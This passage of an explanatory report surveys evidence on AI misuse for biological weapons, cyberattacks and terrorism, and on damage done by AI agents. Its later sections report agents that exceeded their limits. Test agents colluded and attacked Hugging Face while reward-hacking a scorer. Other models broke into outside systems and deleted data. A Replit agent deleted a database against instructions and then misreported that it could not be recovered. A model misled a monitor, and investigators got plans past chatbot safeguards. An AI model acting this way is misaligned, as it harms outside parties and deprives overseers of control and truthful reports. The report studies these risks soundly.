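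The laboratory trial supports them only in part. More than half of the internet-only group managed the first core task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in five managed the second or the third, even though they had 156 hours and everything was provided.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's notebooks and conversations and found that bad advice had also hindered participants. The second core task began with a choice that participants could work out entirely at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who ordered supplies had chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. By Rodriguez and colleagues' count, only 29 people had a plan for their last attempt that could have worked,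 and 12 of them succeeded.

On the original figures, about 21% of the people who chose the right plan completed the task. On the new figures, up to 41% did, which makes the manual work look less difficult. The second figure may overstate how well everyone else would have done with the right plan, because the people who chose it were perhaps more careful or more able to begin with. Still, even a skilled person would have failed with a wrong plan.

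This matters for forecasting because models can improve at giving advice much faster than people improve at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but this prediction is untested. They work on biosecurity at SecureBio, whose researchers also took part in Zhang and colleagues' study.

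### Newer models and trained biologists

Both laboratory trials used models that are now more than a year old. According to METR, the larger trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, and companies launched four frontier models while it was running. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they rely on quicker tests, in which people write plans and specialists grade them.

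OpenAI ran an early test of this kind in 2024 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the people who knew more appeared to benefit more.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, in two biological uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic scenario. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the company's published assessment, reports that average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 without AI to 0.68 with a version of Mythos Preview that worked as an agent. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

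The gain from one model to the next is substantial. But a protocol with four critical errors would presumably fail, and the trials with novices showed that a good score on paper may not lead to success in a laboratory. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it ran the trial on its own product, although a finding of high uplift is unlikely to help it sell the model.

No study has yet examined trained biologists doing physical lab work with help from current models. METR argues that researchers should start piloting such studies now. It says they are harder to run than trials with novices because experts are difficult to recruit, there is no agreed measure of success for truly new research, and experiments close to real weapons work need much stricter oversight.

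### Is the danger overstated?

Sceptics have long argued that the fears exceed the evidence. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research available at the time and judged much of it speculative or weak in method. They concluded that the models of the day posed no immediate biological risk and called for more rigorous tests. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* (2026), an anonymous biologist takes a harder line, arguing that restrictions should rest on "actual empirical data and careful study", not on an imagined catastrophe alone.

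Hong and colleagues have now supplied some of that data, and their result supports the sceptics on novices and mid-2025 models. Before learning the result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

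The forecasters also said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. On this view, a fivefold increase in laboratory success would only roughly double the risk, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught, and few groups have ever attempted mass killing of this kind.

A stronger reply to the sceptics is that trained biologists are a greater concern than novices. They already have the manual skills, know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so a smaller improvement in the model could be enough for them to succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 untrained people want to build a weapon and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. A fivefold uplift raises the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 0.5. If ten trained people have the same aim and a 1 in 10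 chance each, doubling their chances raises the expected number from one to two, so the smaller uplift does more harm.

Other numbers would change the example's result, and nobody knows the real ones. Experts may also gain little where they already know what the model could tell them. But a trial that finds no uplift among undergraduates is weak evidence about experts, and novice uplift is not a reliable early warning if experts are likely to reach a dangerous level first.

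### Five cases that Anthropic could not classify

Trials show what people can do with AI, but not who is trying to misuse it. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, provides some evidence on this. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. All of the research could also have had a peaceful purpose. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists intended harm, and withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

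In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, was intended to make a virus more harmful, which can aid vaccine development but is also dangerous. Anthropic found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in places where the company does not offer Claude. It banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit papers from it.

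In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a virus with pandemic potential. The filters kept this work off the stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker models had given mostly clerical help. In the third, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The filters allowed the request because its stated aim was to make a virus weaker, although the same knowledge could help someone keep a virus dangerous.

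The other two cases involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things and are covered by both the biological and chemical weapons treaties. Both researchers described their goals as mainly medical. One of them told Claude to keep the identities of certain substances vague in progress reports for a national research programme. This could indicate concealment, though scientists also have ordinary reasons to keep unpublished work confidential. The filters hardly interfered in either case, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge new research by specialists.

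None of the five cases measures uplift, since nobody knows how the same scientists would have done without Claude. The claim that the help in the second case was limited is Anthropic's own estimate. The cases were also selected as the most notable ones. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

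Outside experts drew firmer conclusions than Anthropic did. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Anthropic's published evidence does not establish this, and its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the first project into a weapon.

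The five cases do weaken the assumption, made in most of the trials, that the user is a lone amateur. These users were working scientists, apparently with laboratories and colleagues, and some had state support. Anthropic says evaluations clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help such people with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. It has therefore put stronger precautionary safeguards on its recent models.

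## Misuse for cyberattacks and armed violence

"Large-scale" misuse can mean that one person harms many victims, as when a thief breaks into a software supplier and copies data belonging to thousands of its customers. It can also mean that a single attack kills or injures many people, as a bomb in a crowded street can. Most of the evidence on AI concerns the first kind. Hackers with AI now reach dozens of organisations at once, but there is little evidence that AI has made any particular attack deadlier.

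### Break-ins with many victims

The Anthropic report that described the five biological cases also covers hackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the groups give an idea of the range:

| Who | How many organisations | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, apparently working for the state | More than 20 targeted, mostly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and Europe | Automated most of the work, while people chose the targets |
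| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group | Thousands, reached through one software supplier | Sped up the theft; in a separate break-in at another supplier, did nearly all the work |
| Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates | About 50 targeted | Looked for software flaws around the clock and ran many tasks in parallel |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 targeted, at least 14 entered | Wrote the tools and managed other AI agents |
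| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Searched for weaknesses with little supervision |

Some break-ins took only two or three hours. Anthropic believes campaigns like these would have required teams of skilled people a year earlier. As with the biological cases, this is a judgement rather than a measurement of uplift, and Anthropic picked the most notable examples. The company sees only what people do with its own models.

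Highly automated attacks did not always cause serious damage, and in several of the worst break-ins a person directed every step. AI mainly reduced the effort each attack took, so targets that had not been worth a skilled hacker's time became worth attacking.

The victims lost data, privacy and sometimes money. The ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology company, including millions of payment card records, and got into an airline's systems that held records on tens of millions of passengers. Anthropic does not report any physical injuries, but two of the campaigns created a risk of them. The French-speaking activist built a website where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name, which could help someone find and attack them. The Russian spies copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software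 for a drone's vision system. If Russia used the stolen material to defeat military drones, people could die as a result, but no outsider could link a particular battlefield death to the theft.

### Warnings from Britain and the United States

Government agencies saw AI-assisted attacks increase in the autumn of 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out much of a break-in. Developers had originally made this software for testing an organisation's own defences. The NCSC said it made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

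Three weeks earlier, the agency had sounded less certain that attacks were increasing. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had seen a surge in the discovery of software flaws but no corresponding rise in their exploitation. The two statements may be compatible, because if hackers switch from manual methods to AI, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises even when the total does not. The NCSC has not published counts that would settle the question.

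On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. Critical infrastructure means services a country cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water and hospitals, and the FBI also includes government and law enforcement. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools against federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure operators.

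According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the FBI gave no number of incidents, identified no victims, and said people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. One of the tools was free to download from July until its hosting site removed it on 8 October. A later count found 8,427 copies visible on the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and defenders, so the figure is not a count of attackers, but it suggests that removing the tool had little effect on its spread.

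### When a cyberattack injures people

A cyberattack injures people by interrupting services that keep them safe. A hospital that loses its computers may have to postpone operations or wait longer for test results. A power cut can stop medical equipment at home or heating in winter, and a fault at a waterworks can leave a city without safe water. In each case, the attack must get past several further barriers before it hurts anyone. Stealing a power company's email does not cut off the power, because the equipment that controls the grid usually runs on separate systems. Even if the power goes out, hospitals have generators and engineers can often restore the supply by hand.

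These barriers have sometimes failed without any known help from AI. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. In June 2024, criminals disabled a company that analysed blood samples for several London hospitals. A year later, one of the hospital trusts confirmed that a long wait for a blood test, caused by the attack, was one of the factors that contributed to a patient's death.

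There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI-assisted cyberattack that injured or killed anyone. The nearest reports are of interruptions. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, writes that some of the attacks seen by the NCSC caused downtime, but does not say whose systems stopped working. In one of Anthropic's cases, the hackers claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but there is no report that they did so.

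The lack of confirmed deaths is somewhat reassuring, but the record is short. The rise the NCSC described began in September 2026, and it took a year to establish the London attack's role in one patient's death. A doctor treating someone after a delay may have no reason to ask about a cyberattack, let alone whether the attackers used AI.

The London attack also shows how a cyberattack that affects many organisations can cause many casualties. A break-in at a supplier spreads to its customers. This costs money if the customers are shops, but if they are hospitals, it can endanger patients in all of them at once.

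Whether attackers will aim AI at such targets depends partly on who they are. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that the NCSC linked three quarters of the past year's attacks on critical British infrastructure to hostile states. States already have skilled hackers, so AI may add less to their abilities, and they have reasons to hold back, such as fear of retaliation. Criminals usually want money, but an attack can cause a death whether or not they intend it, as the one in London did. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC expects the danger to grow, with attackers probably using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure.

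In all of these cases, people set out to break in. AI agents have also broken into companies' systems when nobody told them to, which raises different questions about control.

### Chatbots in terrorist plots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has counted "at least eleven" plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 in which the plotters used generative AI for planning or preparation, excluding propaganda. The paper that gives this count, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026), also analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots had supported. In one recent case, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in August on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that the teenager may have used AI in the planning, but have not disclosed what it contributed.

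Eleven or twelve is a small number, but not negligible compared with the number of terrorist attacks. Cook (2026) reports in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* that European Union countries recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, about half of which failed or were stopped. The attacks killed six people, and none was a mass-casualty attack. ICCT's figure cannot be expressed as a percentage of the EU figure, because it covers a longer period and another continent, and includes extremist plots that Europol, the EU's police agency, might not count.

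The number is also little help in judging whether the plots depended on AI. Chatbots are now so widely used that many plotters will have consulted one about something, just as they will have used a search engine or a phone. In the best-known attacks, the chatbot's contribution was either very small or is unknown.

In May 2025, a 16-year-old stabbed three fellow pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. He had written a manifesto with the help of ChatGPT, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). ChatGPT may have improved the manifesto, but he did not need its help to carry out the stabbing.

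AI's role in the deadly explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025 is harder to judge. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that a group aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. AI contributed to the deaths if the answers corrected a mistake that would otherwise have stopped the bomb from working, but not if they only repeated what the group already knew or could easily have found. People built bombs long before chatbots existed, so the attack was probably possible without one, though perhaps not for this group or as soon.

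*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova et al., 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that the overall terrorist threat persists but has not fundamentally changed. Most of those reports came out in 2025, so they would miss anything that newer models have made possible.

### What former Boko Haram members describe

The most detailed account of an armed group's use of AI comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. The interviewees came from both of its rival factions, one of which is Islamic State West Africa Province. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both factions had set up AI units and that members of Islamic State had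 trained commanders to use chatbots. The former members named most major chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

They said the group had used AI to plan attacks, build more powerful explosive devices, maintain weapons and avoid detection. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, it also used AI to review missions afterwards. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (Washington Examiner, *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026). By this account, AI provided some of the guidance that an experienced instructor would.

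AI's guidance was not always good. One faction used AI to learn how to jump over trenches on motorcycles, as fighters had done in a film. Eighteen of its men died in training, and eight managed the jump.

Boko Haram could kill people without AI. It bombed the United Nations building in Abuja in 2011, more than eleven years before the release of ChatGPT, and has killed many thousands of people. AI could still have made particular attacks more accurate or more destructive, but interviews cannot show how many more people died as a result. They rely on the memories of former members, who may exaggerate the group's sophistication or play down their own part. As Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises Juelich's claim, AI may currently be giving such groups only some help in planning attacks and solving technical problems.

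The study may also understate what is possible now, because former members can describe only the models available before they left the group. Some said the group had previously considered weapons that could cause mass casualties. Juelich found that the group's actual use of AI remained conventional, but regards its interest in such weapons, together with its enthusiasm for AI, as a warning.

### What chatbots provide to testers

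Two tests examined the chatbots instead of the people using them. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists online, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases. It judged 32% of the answers "genuinely usable", DW reports. That figure is a share of requests, though it is sometimes described as a third of the models being willing to help. The models refused about 80% of the requests about explosives but only about a third of those about several other kinds of weapon.

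A usable answer does not necessarily make a user more capable of causing harm. The test did not establish whether a person with a search engine would have found the same information, and nobody tried to act on the answers. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that "a determined person will eventually find most information". In his view, the models make that information faster and easier to get and more complete, and a conversation can help a user in ways that a manual cannot.

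The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the US government on behalf of Congress, went further by asking chatbots for whole attack plans. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the previous spring. Two of the chatbots produced plans for bombings meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, and concluded that they were feasible.

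Every test triggered the chatbot's safeguards. Some chatbots refused or removed information, and some companies suspended the investigators' accounts, but the investigators still got their plans. The safeguards delayed them and created records that a company could have passed to the police, which would matter more to a real plotter than to federal investigators.

GAO acknowledged that the information in the plans was not new. AI put it together, which GAO says would otherwise have taken weeks or months. Someone with patience and some research skills could therefore have produced the plans without AI. Professional investigators have both, so their success is weaker evidence of what an impulsive teenager could do with AI. GAO also did not build a bomb, and most plotters may fail when they try to obtain materials and assemble a device without an accident or an arrest.

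### Rockets and drones

AI can contribute more directly to a weapon when the missing part is software. Anthropic found six cases in which people used Claude to write software for conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that a cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres and several other missile designs. Its members used Claude's coding tool in place of software engineers. They test-fired a guided rocket, but the test seems to have failed. In one of the Russian cases, freelancers were working on a swarm of attack drones.

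The cell in Yemen is perhaps the clearest of these cases of AI doing work that a group might have been unable to do itself, because engineers who can write guidance software are scarce and expensive. But as far as anyone outside the cell knows, the software did not lead to a working rocket. Armed groups and states also built guided weapons before they had AI, so a well-funded programme could have hired engineers instead.

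To see how good the models are at such work, Anthropic gave them a simulated drone and asked them to write software that would fly it into a vehicle. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives these hit rates:

| Model | Parked, easily visible car | All nine levels of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 20% |
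| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0.7% |

None of the models could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, surrounded by decoys or trying to get away. A real drone would also face problems that a simulation leaves out, and Anthropic notes that access to materials and manufacturing equipment remains an important constraint. Opus 5 far outperformed Kimi K3, so for now, blocking such requests on the strongest models denies attackers a capability they could not get by downloading that open-weight model. The benefit of blocking these requests will shrink as open-weight models improve.

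### Familiar attacks, done faster

On a sceptical reading of the evidence, attackers mostly use AI to do familiar things faster. Much of the support for this view comes from organisations that are worried about AI. Anthropic says none of its cyber cases depended on a technique new to defenders, and the NCSC and GAO say much the same about the attacks and plans they examined. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that AI is unlikely to make attacks more successful or much more common, though more of them will involve AI in some way.

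The reading is probably right about what has happened so far, but it has different implications for cyberattacks and violence. Nearly all the work of a cyberattack takes place at a computer, so AI that does the work faster allows more attacks. Suppose that one in 2,000 break-ins at healthcare organisations contributes to a patient's death. If break-ins rise from 2,000 to 10,000 a year, expected deaths rise from one to five, even though no single attack has become more dangerous. Familiar attacks that take little effort can therefore cause severe harm if there are enough of them.

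Defenders are also getting faster. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. But a fix protects only organisations that install it. Many hospitals and waterworks run old equipment that is difficult to update or no longer receives fixes, and the NCSC expects attackers to exploit such equipment by 2028.

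Planning is only part of carrying out a bombing or shooting. Reducing it from weeks to hours makes little difference if the attacker still needs months to obtain materials or lacks the nerve to go through with it. Faster planning could matter more to people who would otherwise have given up or made a fatal mistake. About a third of those arrested on suspicion of terrorism in the EU in 2025 were under 18. Few teenagers have an experienced bomb-maker to consult, and Hadley worries that a chatbot could become their "bomb-making coach".

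Researchers could test this by comparing how often plots succeed with and without AI, after allowing for the type of attack and the plotters' experience. With only a dozen known plots in Europe and North America, even a large effect would be hard to detect. Plots that police foil may also be more likely to be counted as involving AI, because officers who seize a suspect's phone can read any AI conversations on it, while a successful attacker may have destroyed the evidence.

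## Damage done by AI agents without an attacker

In 2026, AI agents being tested on their hacking skills at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of outside companies that nobody had asked them to attack. Other agents have deleted a business's records or sent false information to the police while doing more ordinary work. No injuries have been reported in any of these cases, so their relevance to severe harm depends on whether the same causes could operate in more dangerous settings.

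### How a harmless task leads to damage

In an AI agent, a language model reads its task and chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. Software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again. This loop sometimes repeats thousands of times without anyone watching.

An agent can do damage only if it has access to something that matters, such as a live database or an open internet connection. It must also keep going when the straightforward approach fails. Developers encourage this persistence by rewarding models in training for completing tasks, which can also teach them to get a passing score in ways nobody intended, known as reward hacking. Persistence becomes dangerous when the agent acts on a false description of its situation that it wrote in its reasoning, or when it treats a restriction as a technical problem to solve.

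In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building with it, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. Lemkin restored it, but without a stored copy the loss would have been permanent.

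An ordinary error is a slip or misunderstanding, such as emptying the wrong folder. An agent is reckless if it has signs that its next step could do harm and takes it anyway for the sake of the task. The Replit case is probably closer to recklessness, because Lemkin's instruction was explicit. Loss of control is more serious, because people can no longer direct or stop the system.

An AI agent can cause this kind of damage without having aims of its own. People could lose control of an agent that was only trying to finish its assignment if it acted faster than they could follow. A model that pursued its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance to protect another model, would be harder to control. Anthropic calls this "agentic misalignment."

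### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

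Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours of making contact, they could produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. However, they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

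Early coverage, including *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), described the attack as a search for the test's answers. METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. In 97 cases the reasoning showed an interest in the scorer, and in 89 it showed an interest in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for around 60% of the agents and solutions for around 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, so the order of the motives is more reliable than the percentages.

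The agents were reckless, not just mistaken. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

The agents told one another what they had found, whereas Waymo's faulty robotaxis each came across closed lanes separately. Of the 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Hundreds of similar agents failed together because one of them had found an opening.

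Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so people could still stop them. But *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July. OpenAI could have ended the test at any time, but during the attack it did not know there was a reason to. Being able to stop agents gives a company little control in practice if it does not know what they are doing.

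The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models. According to a later finding summarised by Elastic, a security company, the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to hacking tests, in five datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) cautions that the agents may have been able to change released software, even though no unauthorised change was found. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and California later sued OpenAI over the break-in.

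A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. This is reassuring, but nobody knows whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, a question that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded.

The investigation had other limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. METR says the report notes any important removals. The researchers could not run the unreleased model behind most of the attack. They also relied heavily on AI to read the records, including GPT-5.6 Sol. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that this model was responsible for roughly 5% of the activity. The investigation did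 not cover the agents' break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found four similar cases. In each case, a model was asked to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left them connected. Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September 2026.

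| Model | What it got wrong | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Took the real internet for a simulation | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Assumed that a real company with the fictional target's name was part of the test | Copied user data and deleted records |
| Unreleased research model | Took the real internet for a replica | Broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real |
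| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Treated outside systems as part of the test | Broke into them after failing to abandon its task |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It came out before the company had found the Opus 4.6 case, and it did not mention the deleted records. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

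The best support for the change comes from experiments with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in about 1% of its steps. This suggests that it could recognise the signs but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

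Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to publishing the software. Stronger signs that the environment was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without them. A plain statement that the system was on the public internet did stop it from publishing by its original route, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

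These break-ins were very rare. The first three cases came from six test runs out of about 141,000 in which a model might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. But when it simulated the conditions of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. The break-ins were probably rare because few tests had the same combination of faults, not because the models seldom behaved this way under those conditions. Anthropic acknowledges that simulated results may not carry over exactly to the real internet.

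Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and stronger safeguards are running. The argument is reasonable, but the problem did not depend on a faulty internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions.

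### A false tip to the police

Some of the agents in Anthropic's October 2026 report had not been told to attack anything. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the police department's tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

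Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. The false tip looks more like an ordinary error than a determined attempt to get past a restriction. Other models in the same report worked around restrictions, in some cases to reach data that a website charged for, and exploited flaws in outside servers.

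The police website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, almost 12 weeks after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

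### When an incident is a near miss

An event that does some harm can also be a near miss if something much worse could realistically have followed. Hugging Face suffered real damage. If the agents could also have altered software that other companies download from it, its users narrowly avoided greater harm.

The reason these incidents did not cause serious harm matters as much as the outcome. A spam filter stopped the false tip, and it would probably stop many similar ones. Mythos 5's malicious software caused little damage partly because of who installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that were checking new software for threats. A hospital might install the next such package before a security company checks it.

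Companies learn about such differences only if they record and investigate the incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers.

### Do small incidents predict large ones?

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every workplace accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If the ratio were fixed, anyone could estimate the number of disasters by counting near misses, and preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion. A fixed ratio would be very useful for AI agents, which have already caused many small incidents but no disasters.

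Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele object that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. Between the early 1990s and 2018, the rate of recorded injuries in US private industry fell by about two thirds, while the rate of deaths at work fell by about a third. Employers may have become less likely to record minor injuries, but a gap that large is hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio of injuries to deaths. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries, but preventing falls and cuts did little to prevent the explosion that killed 15 people there in 2005.

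Heinrich's ratio was meant for accidents of the same kind, and the idea is more plausible when limited to them. A worker who trips on a loose step may be unhurt or may break their neck, depending on how they land. By the same reasoning, false tips to the police are of little use in judging how likely an agent is to damage a power station, but an agent overriding a restriction in a test is relevant to whether one might do so in a hospital.

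Even then, the ratio depends on what the agents can reach. Suppose agents exceed their limits in 1,000 recorded incidents a year. If they handle only documents and code, and one such incident in 100,000 kills someone, the expected number of fatal incidents is 0.01 a year. If companies then let the same agents control equipment, and the share rises to one in 1,000, the expected number becomes one a year. The number of small incidents would be unchanged, so people tracking it would not see that the risk of deaths had risen.

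Machines that can injure people often have limits that do not depend on the software controlling them, such as a valve that opens by itself when the pressure gets too high. Limits that exist only in software offer less protection against an agent that tries to get around them, particularly if it can change the software. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

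Small incidents are more useful for finding causes than for forecasting deaths. The US aviation authorities have collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, but warn against using them to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. AI agents should produce plenty of incidents to study. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, puts attempts to get around restrictions at less than 0.01% of the model's outputs. At half that rate, ten million outputs would contain 500 attempts. Investigations of the July break-ins have already found impossible test tasks and unchecked internet connections, which developers can fix before they give agents control of anything more dangerous.

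## Irreversible damage

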